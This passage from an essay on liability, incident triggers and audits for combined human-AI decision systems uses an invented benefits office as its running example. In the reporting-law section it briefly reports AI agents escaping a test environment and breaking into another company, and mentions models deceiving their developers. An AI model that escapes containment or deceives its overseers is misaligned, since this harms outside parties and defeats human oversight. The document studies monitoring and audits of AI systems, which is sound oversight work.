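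"Thin" identity would tie each AI action to the human behind it, much as banks must identify their customers. Courts could then apply ordinary rules about who should pay. "Thick" identity would separate one AI agent from another by sorting copies and models into lasting units with stable, coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think thick identity is necessary for deterring AI agents directly, because penalising the wrong agent would have no deterrent effect.

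They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, to supply both. Like an ordinary corporation, it could own property, make contracts and defend lawsuits in its own name, but AIs would run it. Identifiable humans would have to own it, which would provide thin identity. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's secure digital certificate. The owners would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited permissions on to other AIs.

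Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and the A-corp would hold both. A manager that gave control to AIs with different goals would risk losing these resources, and A-corps that often made this mistake would go broke. The survivors would behave like agents with coherent goals, and would take precautions to avoid losing resources to damages.

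Some legal scholars think it is enough to hold humans liable. Arbel and colleagues reply that the responsible human may be dead, insolvent or abroad, and that even a careful owner can't watch every decision without losing the benefit of delegating. They argue that if a Wal-Mart employee went on a killing spree, it would be perverse if the law could hold only Wal-Mart liable. They answer the objection that AIs may not be conscious by saying that incentives only have to change behaviour. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki wants to ban businesses run by algorithms, which he thinks would mostly serve criminals. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would help prevent crime by both AIs and their users. If A-corps tried to move to countries with lax rules, governments could make access to American markets and computing power conditional on compliance.

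These replies support thin identity better than thick identity. That competition will produce coherent A-corps is a prediction, and human corporations can survive for decades with departments that work against each other. An A-corp with few assets could also do more damage than it could pay for. Arbel and colleagues would hold its owners responsible if the owners could reasonably have prevented the harm, so a victim might have to investigate them after all. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem.

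An A-corp would take closed assessment very far, because a court could make it pay without working out which AI inside had acted. It would also give a legal basis to something like the argument Rivers found remarkable, that the AI is a separate entity, though this entity would have assets and a known owner. The benefits office has little need for an A-corp, because the agency is already a legal person and knows who supplied its model. The caseworker would also have no obvious place in a corporation run by AIs.

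### Payment and repair

The best argument for closed liability is that victims shouldn't have to wait for an investigation, or pay for one. Moffatt got a decision about fifteen months after first applying for the refund, and Rivers decided the case on the documents alone. An expert examination of the chatbot would probably have cost far more than the $812 he awarded. But a presumption of fault doesn't guarantee a quick result if the defendants fight it, as in Ybarra's case, which ended almost ten years after his operation.

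Closed liability also gives the organisation a reason to look inside its own system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee argues that the prospect of paying motivates companies to invest in testing and monitoring. An agency that keeps compensating people who have duplicate slips can send its own staff, who know the office better than a court does, to find out why the duplicates occur.

How strong this incentive is depends on how many victims claim. Suppose that the duplicate-slip error causes 100 wrongful refusals a year, that each successful claim costs the agency $500 on top of the arrears, and that a check for duplicates costs $20,000 a year. If everyone claims, the agency pays $50,000 a year and saves money by adding the check. If only one in ten claims, it pays $5,000, and leaving the fault in place is cheaper. In general, if $n$ people suffer the error, a share $p$ of them claim,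 each claim costs $L$ and the repair costs $F$, the repair pays for itself only when

$$npL>F$$

People who have just lost their income may find it hard to pursue a claim, and many won't know that the refusal was wrong. A court could multiply each award by ten to make up for the missing claims, but only if it knew that one victim in ten comes forward. And because a public agency pays with public money, the awards may have little effect on the manager who set the quota.

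Even an organisation that wants to fix the fault may not learn from a judgment what to change. Nobody at Ybarra's hospital could have known what to change, because nobody had found out what injured him. Air Canada knew exactly which answer was wrong, but it learned this from Moffatt's complaint and screenshot, and it had noted the problem for correction a year before the tribunal ruled.

Errors in a benefits office are often less obvious than that, and the amount the agency pays doesn't show what caused them. Hydari and Muzaffar describe a problem they call "rule debt", which builds up when an organisation's decision rules move into informal instructions to AI agents, with no owner, version history or record of tests. An agency with much rule debt might be unable to tell which rule it had applied to a claim.

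Paying the claimant can also leave other people exposed to the same fault. If the agency settles quietly, the model keeps counting slips twice in every other office that bought it, unless a duty to report incidents applies. The provider may first hear of the problem when the agency tries to recover its money. To succeed, the agency will probably have to show how much of the fault was the provider's, which means doing the investigation that the claimant avoided.

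## What should trigger opening the system

A trigger is an event or measurement, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to open the system. Without one, an organization can put off an inquiry it needs. A benefits agency, for example, may compensate the people it wrongs but leave the fault in place. Someone eventually has to look inside, but the agency has reasons to delay, because an inquiry takes staff away from claims and may find that the manager's quota was to blame. There are five main kinds of trigger, and each misses certain faults.

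| Trigger | Example in the benefits office | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | A claimant loses her home after a wrongful refusal | Failures grave enough for someone to notice | Small losses spread over many people |
| Near miss | A caseworker spots two identical May slips just before confirming a refusal | Faults that have not yet hurt anyone | Errors that nobody catches |
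| Statistical shift | Caseworkers suddenly change twice as many recommendations | Changes too scattered to see in any one file | Faults present from the start |
| Challenge by an affected person | A claimant appeals | Errors that the office takes for correct decisions | People who don't know they could appeal, and mistaken grants |
| Change to the model, staff or task | The provider ships a new version | New risks, before the first bad decision | Slow changes that nobody decided on |

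Serious harm is the trigger that needs the least preparation, since somebody usually complains, but it is also the last to occur. It works better for car crashes than for benefits decisions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) repeats the argument that some harms look insignificant individually and become severe only in aggregate. An example could be a thousand claimants who each lose a month's support.

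Near misses come earlier. According to Sidhu and colleagues, mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. It is hard to decide which ones matter. Every model error that a caseworker corrects is a kind of near miss, so Office A in the earlier example has 60 in every 1,000 files and Office B has one. If the agency opened the system for each of them, Office A would do little else. If it only counted them, it would conclude that Office B was safer, even though B's caseworkers catch almost none of the model's errors. A more workable rule would be to open the system only for new kinds of error, or for errors that would have cost the claimant more than a set amount.

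A change trigger can catch problems that the other triggers would catch late, but only if somebody tells the agency about the change. A provider may update its model without announcing it, and nobody announces it when caseworkers gradually stop opening the wage slips. The agency also has to decide which changes are large enough to count. A new model version, a new income limit or a cut in the time for each file probably should count, but one caseworker's retirement probably should not. If the provider updates the model every week, the agency can't run a full inquiry each time. It can instead run a fixed set of old files through each new version and look further only if the recommendations differ.

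### Counting overrides

The cheapest statistical trigger is the override rate, the share of all recommendations that the caseworkers change, rightly or wrongly. The office can read it from its logs without working out the right answer in any file. With the symbols used for the joint error rate ($e$ for the model's error rate, $c$ for the catch rate and $f$ for the share of correct recommendations wrongly overturned), the override rate is

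$$r=ec+(1-e)f$$

For Office A this gives 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.069, or 69 overrides in 1,000 files. The number will vary by chance from one batch of files to the next, so the agency needs limits outside which it stops blaming chance. A common choice is three standard deviations on either side:

$$69\pm3\sqrt{1000\times0.069\times0.931}\approx69\pm24$$

An override count below about 45 or above about 93 therefore triggers the alarm. The faulty update adds ten percentage points to the model's error rate and raises overrides to about 128, so the alarm is almost certain to go off in the first full batch.

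Office B normally has one override in 1,000 files, with an upper limit of about four. The same faulty update raises the expected number to three, so an alarm that requires more than four will go off in fewer than one batch in five. If the office used batches of 10,000 files, the update would raise overrides from about 10 to about 30, well above the limit of roughly 19, but by then it would have caused some 980 additional wrong decisions. Office A would have had about 39 additional wrong decisions by the end of its first batch.

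The override rate is thus a good alarm only where the reviewers do their job. Even at Office A it can mislead, as these variations on the example show:

| What happens at Office A | Overrides in 1,000 | Alarm | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 69 | No | 4.9% |
| Faulty update, and caseworkers still catch 60% of errors | 128 | Too many | 8.8% |
| Faulty update, and caseworkers catch none of the new errors | 68 | No | 14.8% |
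| Same model, but overworked caseworkers catch only 20% of errors | 29 | Too few | 8.9% |
| Same model, but caseworkers wrongly overturn 7.6% of correct recommendations | 128 | Too many | 10.8% |

The third row is the most worrying because the error rate triples but the override rate hardly moves if the caseworkers don't recognise the new kind of error. The second and last rows both show 128 overrides, although the model is at fault in one and the caseworkers in the other. An alarm is therefore a reason for the agency to investigate, but it doesn't show where the fault lies.

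Occasional checks of finished decisions cover part of this gap. Suppose an auditor rereads 200 random files from Office B and treats more than about 19 errors as a warning. She should find about 10 errors normally and about 29 after the update, so she would very probably notice the change. At Office A, the count would rise from about 10 to about 18, and she would miss the change more often than not. The override rate works better at A and the sample of decisions works better at B, which is a good reason to use both.

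### Too few overrides, and too many alarms

In the fourth row of the table, the override rate is low because the caseworkers have stopped checking, and the damage is about as bad as that from the faulty update. The lower limit on the override rate is therefore as important as the upper one, although managers tend to welcome a low rate as a sign that the model works.

Office B has no usable lower limit, because three standard deviations below one is a negative number. Even a batch with no overrides at all is normal there. Its caseworkers were already confirming nearly everything when the office worked out what was normal, and a trigger that detects only change can't find a fault that never changes. The agency needs a different test for this, and the formula supplies one. Since wrongful overrides can only add to the total, the catch rate can't be higher than the override rate divided by the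 model's error rate:

$$c\le\frac{r}{e}$$

At Office B, the override rate divided by the model's error rate is 0.001 / 0.05, so the caseworkers catch at most 2% of the model's errors. At Office A the ceiling is 69%, and the caseworkers actually catch 60%. An agency that wants its caseworkers to catch at least half the errors could open the system whenever the ceiling is below 50%, even if the override rate is steady. To calculate the ceiling, the agency must test the model alone on its own files to find the error rate. A fixed minimum number of overrides would be a poor substitute, because if a model errs on only one file in 1,000, a perfectly attentive caseworker may need to override it only once in those 1,000 files.

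The number of false alarms depends mostly on how often the agency checks. Ten caseworkers who each close forty files a day close about 100,000 files a year, or 100 batches of 1,000. A stable rate falls outside limits of three standard deviations by chance about once in 370 checks, so an agency that checks every batch would have a false alarm roughly every four years. With limits of two standard deviations, it would have four or five a year. If it kept the limits at three but checked twenty groups of claimants separately each time, it would make 2,000 checks a year and should expect at least five false alarms.

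These estimates assume that the files are similar from batch to batch. If many seasonal workers claim in November and the model misreads their slips, overrides will rise every November. Comparing each month with the same month in earlier years would help, but the agency should first ask why it keeps using a model that has the same problem every year.

Frequent false alarms waste staff time and may lead staff to check later alerts less carefully. Sidhu and colleagues note that people have to sort and check the alerts that automated monitors produce, and that this burden grows with the number of alerts. Monitors also can't replace people who report problems. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

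### What the law makes companies report

An agency can later ignore triggers it set for itself, whereas legal triggers oblige a company to report to someone outside it. Three current legal triggers differ in which events they cover and in how much a company has to know before it must report.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report a serious incident once they have established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one (European Commission, *Article 73*, text as amended in July 2026). The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) covers cars that drive themselves or help the driver. California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose AI (reporting section reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database).

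| Rule | Events that count | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| US crash-reporting order | A crash with a death, a person taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist struck, or an airbag deployed; for self-driving cars, also a tow-away | 5 days after notice |
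| The same order, self-driving cars only | Lesser crashes, for example with expected property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the following month |
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

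The EU's duty will have little practical effect for a while. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Article 73 also required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) did not appear until 26 September.

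For composite systems, the important difference between the rules is whether a company must first form a view about causes. Under Article 73 it must, at least provisionally. If a caseworker confirmed the wrongful refusal, the provider may be tempted to conclude that she caused it and that there is nothing to report. The law partly anticipates this by counting harm to which the AI led "directly or indirectly". Still, the company decides whether a link is likely, and to decide well it has to look inside the system before the trigger has obliged anyone to do so. (The deployer may also have to act. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the deployer can't reach the provider, or gets no answer within 24 hours, the provider's duties pass to the deployer.)

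The American order avoids this difficulty. A company must report a crash if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended, whoever or whatever was at fault. An attempt to switch the automation on counts too, even if the car rejected it. A crash must therefore be reported even if the car handed control back to the driver two seconds before impact. The company also can't wait until it has verified the facts, because a news report or a customer's complaint is enough to start the reporting deadline. The order covers driver-assistance systems in which the car steers and brakes while a human driver has to stay fully engaged, so many of the crashes involve composite systems in the strict sense. Investigators can work out later what the driver and the software each contributed.

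The reporting threshold is higher for these shared systems, though. A crash in which a self-driving car dents a parked van may belong in the monthly reports, but the same crash by a driver using assistance software doesn't. The reports therefore leave out small crashes that might have shown how drivers and software fail together.

The order counts only the crashes that companies find out about, a weakness that any harm-based trigger shares. Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* relays a Reuters report that Tesla had reported over 1,500 crashes, and 40 of the 45 fatal ones. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, pointed out that Tesla had more such cars on the road than other companies and collected more real-time crash data. A company that looks less carefully may therefore appear safer. Donald Trump's transition team reportedly wanted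 to repeal the order as "excessive" data collection, but NHTSA kept it in a reduced form.

Using crashes as the trigger also leaves out near misses. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes a July 2026 letter in which NHTSA warned driverless-car developers about "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. The crash-reporting duty would not apply when a car delays an ambulance without a crash.

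California's threshold led to a more conspicuous omission. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. This is not very surprising, because most categories in the law's definition of a reportable incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Only the category on deceptive models covers danger that has not yet become harm. Sidhu and colleagues report that New York has since adopted the same definition, replacing one that started at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

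OpenAI itself then asked California to strengthen the law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

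None of the three rules fits the benefits office well. The American and Californian rules cover other matters. Under Article 73, a wrongful refusal would probably count only if it breached an obligation that protects fundamental rights, and a provider might not recognise a duplicated wage slip as such a breach. The claimant's challenge is therefore likely to matter more than the rules.

### The SCHUFA case

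Challenges by affected people have one great advantage, which is that the person who brings one doesn't have to convince the organisation that anything is wrong before she starts. They can still founder when two organisations share a decision and each points to the other. That happened to a German woman known as OQ, whose case became the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union.)

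SCHUFA is a private company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the information to lenders. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered false. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method. It refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them, because these were trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

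EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. People subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". On SCHUFA's account, OQ had no such claim against SCHUFA, because SCHUFA had made no decision. She might have had a claim against the lender, but the lender generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so the system stayed closed.

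Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected OQ's October 2018 complaint in June 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU. In December 2023 the CJEU held that the score is itself the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant, carry out or end a contract. The CJEU reasoned that companies could otherwise get round the law by splitting a decision into a score and a formality. Such scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies, such as a national law that authorises it with suitable safeguards.

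The CJEU based this conclusion on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" in which the score is too low. It did not examine how anybody at the lender had worked. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, notes that the finding settled the least clear point in the case, whether a score is a decision. In effect, the CJEU concluded from closed evidence about outcomes that the human decision-maker hardly mattered.

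### When human involvement is more than a formality

The judgment provides a test of human involvement that the benefits office could easily fail. If caseworkers confirm nearly every refusal the model recommends, the recommendation may count as the decision, even though a caseworker clicks the button. The test is useful because an outsider can apply it to results without interviewing anyone.

But agreement is weak evidence of dependence. A lender that ignored the score and studied each applicant's finances might also refuse almost everyone with a low score, because the score is good at identifying people who can't repay. In a third invented office, the model errs on 1% of files, and the caseworkers catch 90% of the errors without changing any correct recommendations. They change nine recommendations in 1,000, so they agree with the model 99.1% of the time. The figure at Office B is similar,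 at 99.9%, but its review doesn't protect claimants as the third office's does.

Caseworkers who really decide and those who only approve the model's recommendations may both agree with it most of the time, but they differ in how they respond when it is wrong. An agency that wants to show that its caseworkers really decide should therefore report how often they catch the model's errors. It should also show that they have the wage slips, have enough time to read them, and can depart from a recommendation without extra paperwork. Finding these facts requires opening the system. High agreement is a good reason to do so, but it isn't enough to establish whether the caseworkers really decide.

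A court may still treat the score as the decision even when the human review is good, because the CJEU asked how large a part the score plays, and a careful reviewer can give an accurate score a lot of weight. That result would make some sense, because OQ's complaint was that nobody would explain her score to her, and a more attentive loan officer could not have explained it either.

### Opening too often and opening too late

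Inquiries delay other work. If the agency suspends the model whenever an alarm goes off, claimants wait longer for money they need, including the great majority whose claims have nothing wrong. Reporting also takes time. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) estimates that companies spend 19,208 hours a year on crash reports for NHTSA, down from 31,319 under the previous version of the order. The drop comes partly from lighter requirements and partly from companies' practice at reporting and better estimates.

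A reporting deadline achieves little if it is shorter than the time investigators take to respond. NHTSA's earlier order required companies to report the worst crashes within one day, so they had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, but NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. Companies also complained that the rush led to inaccurate reports. NHTSA extended the deadline to five days, but no further, because it thinks it could lose valuable information if it hears later than that.

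Opening a system also exposes the people in it. To measure catch rates, the agency has to record what each caseworker saw, for how long, and what she did next. A manager could use the same records to discipline slow staff. Caseworkers who know that too few overrides will attract attention may start changing harmless recommendations to look alert, which would make the override rate useless as a measure. The agency can reduce this risk by setting the trigger for the office as a whole and looking at individuals only after the office has met it. Opening the system can also expose claimants, since logs contain their data, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover personal details even from records without names.

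Trade secrets are rarely a reason to keep everybody out, though they are a real concern for providers. California exempts SB 53 reports from its public records law, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries. NHTSA, by contrast, publishes most of what it receives and lets companies claim secrecy for only three items: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. California's approach makes companies less afraid to report, while NHTSA's lets outsiders notice patterns that the regulator has missed.

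Waiting, however, can do a lot of harm even over a few days. Office B, with ten caseworkers, decides 1,000 claims in two and a half working days. After the faulty update, it gets about 98 of these wrong that it would otherwise have gotten right. Suppose a first inquiry takes 40 hours, enough to reread 200 files at twelve minutes each. If only one alarm in ten is real, the agency spends 400 hours on inquiries for each real alarm. If the inquiry into the real one ends the fault just one batch of 1,000 claims sooner, the agency has spent about four hours for each wrong decision it prevented. That seems worthwhile, since a wrong decision can leave someone unable to pay her rent.

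Treating the system as a single agent becomes less worthwhile if every alarm leads to interviews, a search of individual logs and a demand for the provider's code. The agency can instead open the system in stages. After a first alarm, it would only have to reread a sample of files alongside the model's recommendations, while the office kept working. If the sample showed a pattern of errors, the agency would go on to staff records and the provider's documents. But a death or an eviction should lead straight to the full inquiry, because the evidence may not last.

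## How an audit examines the people and the AI together

A planned audit runs on a schedule, whether or not anyone has raised an alarm. The auditor can start with finished decisions and look deeper only while her question remains unanswered, so the office doesn't need a full inquiry every year. At the benefits office, she can examine up to five levels.

| Level | Access it needs | What it can show | When to stop |
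|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Results by subgroup | Finished files and claimants' details | Which claimants bear the errors | Every group's error rate is clearly below the agreed limit, and nobody needs to know the cause |
| 2. Case records and logs | Recommendations, model versions, times, overrides | Where a known error entered | The records explain the errors and suggest a repair |
| 3. Tests of the model alone, the caseworkers alone and both together | A copy of the model, closed files, staff time | Whether the combination beats its parts | The answer is clear, and nobody relies on the caseworkers to catch rare errors |
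| 4. Seeded errors | Permission to place false recommendations in the daily work | The catch rate for chosen kinds of error | The estimate is precise enough to act on |
| 5. Training, workload, incentives and model internals | Interviews, staff records, managers, the provider's documents | Why the model errs and why caseworkers miss it | A repair has lowered the error rate in a new test |

Whether the auditor can stop at the first level often depends on the sample size. Suppose the agency tolerates an error rate of up to 8% in any group. If she rereads 100 seasonal workers' claims and finds four wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%, so she has to read more. If she finds 20 wrong in 500, which is also 4%, the range narrows to about 3% to 6%, which is low enough to let an unchanged office continue.

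At the second level, a genuine log can still mislead. If the office's log stores only the first page of each upload, nobody reading it will find the second May slip. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) therefore want every record that supports a conclusion to state whether the observation was complete, which population it came from, and what was left out and why. Without this information, an auditor should draw conclusions only about the part she can see.

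For the third level, she might take 300 closed files and work out the right answers. She then runs the model on all of them, has one group of caseworkers decide them without its recommendations, and has another group decide them with the recommendations. At twelve minutes a file, this takes 120 hours of caseworkers' time. Suppose the model gets 90% right, the caseworkers alone 97%, and the two together 92%. The recommendations are making the caseworkers less accurate, but someone who compared only the 90% and the 92% would credit the caseworkers with an improvement. The agency could try hiding each recommendation until the caseworker has written down her own income figure.

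This test measures the catch rate less precisely when the model makes fewer errors. A model that errs on 10% of files gives the caseworkers about 30 errors to catch in 300 files, but one that errs on 1% gives them about three. To collect 50 real errors from the better model, the auditor would have to reread about 5,000 files, which would take about 1,000 hours.

### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that the auditor places among real cases to see whether the reviewer catches it. She copies closed claims, changes the names, attaches wrong recommendations and puts the copies in the caseworkers' queue. The office must intercept each copy after the decision, so that no letter or payment goes out. Fifty copies take the caseworkers about ten hours.

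Suppose they catch 30 of the 50. The estimated catch rate $\hat c$ is 60%, but another 50 errors would probably give a somewhat different figure. A standard formula for the 95% interval, known as the Wilson interval, is

$$\frac{\hat c+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat c(1-\hat c)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $n=50$ and $z=1.96$, the interval for the catch rate runs from roughly 46% to 72%, which corresponds to a joint error rate between 3.7% and 6.3% at Office A. The auditor would need about 370 planted errors to estimate the catch rate to within five percentage points.

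Fifty are enough for some decisions, though. If Office B's caseworkers catch one of the 50, the interval runs from under 1% to about 10%. Ten hours of caseworkers' time can distinguish two offices that had the same share of wrong decisions.

The result depends heavily on which errors the auditor plants. Suppose 25 of hers are duplicate slips and 25 are misread overtime payments, and the caseworkers catch 24 of the first kind and 6 of the second. That is also 30 in 50, but reporting a 60% catch rate without the breakdown would be misleading. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the model's real ones, the caseworkers will look better than they are. The auditor should copy the pattern of known errors where she can, and add a few kinds that the model might make after an update. The interval also assumes that the planted errors are independent trials. If two exhausted caseworkers account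 for most of the misses, the true uncertainty is larger.

Judging caseworkers by their catch rate alone rewards them for overturning too many recommendations, since a caseworker who overturned every one would catch every error. The auditor should therefore also reread the files in which caseworkers changed a real recommendation, and count how often the model had been right. At Office A that means 69 files in 1,000. Ghanem and Al-Bander say auditors should likewise publish their own false alarm rate next to their detection rate.

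### Reviewers who know about the test

People who know they are being tested may do better than usual, and not only because they want to impress the auditor. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which an overseer collects cues until she has enough evidence to intervene. On an ordinary day, a caseworker expects nearly every recommendation to be right and has a quota to meet, so she collects few cues. If she knows that this week's files contain planted errors, she has reason to open every slip and may need less evidence before she objects. She would then catch more errors but probably also overturn more correct recommendations.

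The auditor can check whether caseworkers are more careful during the test by looking at the files without planted errors. If caseworkers normally change 69 recommendations in 1,000 and change 100 in 1,000 during the test, or take noticeably longer over each file, their catch rate that week probably overstates the usual one. An announced test still gives an approximate upper limit, because caseworkers who catch only 20% of the errors when they are looking for them are unlikely to catch more in their usual work.

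Keeping the test secret would give more realistic figures but could damage staff's trust in the agency. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone that planted errors will appear throughout the year but keep the dates and files secret. Fifty errors over 25 working days add two a day to the 400 files that ten caseworkers close daily, so the test hardly changes how common errors are. If caseworkers become permanently more careful because an error might be planted, the higher catch rate is real for as long as the programme lasts.

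### Finding out why they missed the errors

Gaube and colleagues distinguish the architecture of human oversight from its process. The architecture is a static arrangement of two layers. The task layer contains the AI, its users and their organisation, and the oversight layer contains the people who watch over the task, their tools and their rules. The process is the overseers' work of monitoring, assessing risks, deciding and intervening. An agency can have a complete architecture and hardly any process, for example if caseworkers report duplicate slips to an analyst who never reads the reports.

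They further divide oversight into three layers. In real time, a caseworker corrects one recommendation. At the systemic level, an analyst notices a pattern over several weeks and has the provider change the model. At the compliance level, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. The same person can work in more than one layer, and the caseworker both uses the model and oversees it. An audit that tests only how often she catches errors misses the other two layers, where someone could have kept the error from recurring.

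Their framework also lists what an overseer needs. The information must be available, she must notice it and interpret it correctly, she must be able to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances. The auditor can use this list to sort the 20 misses by interviewing the caseworkers and looking at what was on their screens. In an invented breakdown:

- in eight cases, the second slip was behind a tab that the caseworker had no reason to open;
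- in five, both slips were on the screen but she didn't notice that they were the same;
- in four, she noticed and assumed that the claimant had two jobs;
- in three, she suspected a mistake but didn't want to do the paperwork for an override.

Training might help with the middle two groups, but the first needs a different screen and the last needs a different rule. If an agency responded to a 60% catch rate only by training everyone, it would leave at least 11 of the 20 misses unaddressed. Caseworkers may be wrong about why they missed something, so the auditor should repeat the seeded test with the new screen or a lower quota before finishing the audit.

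Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. This shows that the template can help people find gaps on paper, but the study did not measure whether using it reduces errors.

The auditor examines the model's internals last because she can often do without them. She can find the missing check for duplicates by submitting a slip twice. She needs the provider's code or training data if the errors follow no pattern she can reproduce from outside, or if the provider says it has repaired a fault and she can't test the repair.

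### Grading the auditor's independence

The agency might ask an AI agent to reread 5,000 files instead of paying people for 1,000 hours. But if that agent runs on the same model as the system it checks, it may make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose rating an audit's independence with three scores, each from 0 to 3. *P*, for principal, depends on who controls the auditor. *S*, for substrate, measures how little the auditing AI shares with the audited AI in models, tools, safety filters and hosting. *E*, for evidence, depends on whose tampering the records would reveal.

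| Score | *P* | *S* | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited AI or its operators review themselves | Same model and version, same tools and hosting | Nobody's; the AI's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Different version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | The AI's; logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Also later changes by the operator or provider; signed records with an outside witness |
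| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared learned component, and a separate route to the data | Also records that the provider fabricates from the start; proof from secure hardware or computation |

The audit's grade is the lowest of the three:

$$g=\min(P,S,E)$$

An auditor appointed by a regulator ($P=3$) who runs the audited party's own model ($S=0$) on its self-reported logs ($E=0$) gets a grade of 0. Ghanem and Al-Bander use the lowest score as the grade because anyone who wants an undeserved clean report needs to exploit only one weakness. If they used the average, appointment by a regulator could make up for logs that anybody could rewrite.

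The score for *S* rests on a calculation about shared mistakes. Suppose that two reviewers each miss a share $p$ of faults and that their misses have correlation $\rho$. The chance that both miss a fault is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both miss 1%, so the second catches nine in ten of the faults the first missed. If their misses are perfectly correlated, the second catches none of them. Ghanem and Al-Bander derive a correlation of about 0.44 from an earlier study, in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent judges. At that correlation, both reviewers miss about 5% of faults, and the second catches only about half of those the first missed. The judges were rating AI outputs, not conducting audits, so the figure is only indicative.

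A human who redoes a check counts differently because she shares no model, training data or safety filter with the AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat her, for that check, like a fixed, rule-based verifier at grade 3 of the *S* scale. She isn't fully independent, since a blurred slip is hard for both her and the AI to read, and if she works from the same incomplete record, she will lack the same information. She also counts this way only if she redoes the work. Someone who reads the AI's answer and agrees with it adds little, for the same reason that Office B's caseworkers add little.

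Ghanem and Al-Bander also compare several arrangements in a mathematical model whose inputs they chose. In the worst case, an outside firm that uses the audited party's model family on tamper-evident records finds and reports 8.9% of the faults that the audited AI missed. An internal team with different technology and better-protected records finds and reports 51.6%, or 30.6% under a less generous assumption. Although these figures are not measurements, they show why using a different model may improve an audit more than using auditors with a different employer. They also show a weakness of using the minimum score as the grade, since audits with a grade of 1 range from 0% to 51.6% in the same calculation. The protocol therefore requires auditors to publish all three scores.

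The protocol is for AI agents that act with little supervision. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that a model that scores applications for a human to decide needs only a conventional audit. The benefits office uses such a model, so the protocol's scores become relevant there mainly when the auditor brings in an agent of her own.

### Auditors who accept the AI's draft

An auditor who uses AI can fall into the same habits as the caseworkers she is auditing. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 students, most with no auditing experience, to provoke failures in an AI shopping assistant. Each student worked for twelve minutes without help and twelve with three AI agents, and about half started without help. One agent suggested attacks, one flagged possible failures in the conversation, and one drafted the report.

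The students' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with the agents. The average number of attack strategies per student rose from 2.5 to 3.3, though only 38 of the 71 students used more strategies, while 26 used the same number and 7 used fewer. The students themselves judged whether an attack had succeeded, and the flags may have influenced them. No one checked the conversations afterwards without knowing whether the student had used the agents.

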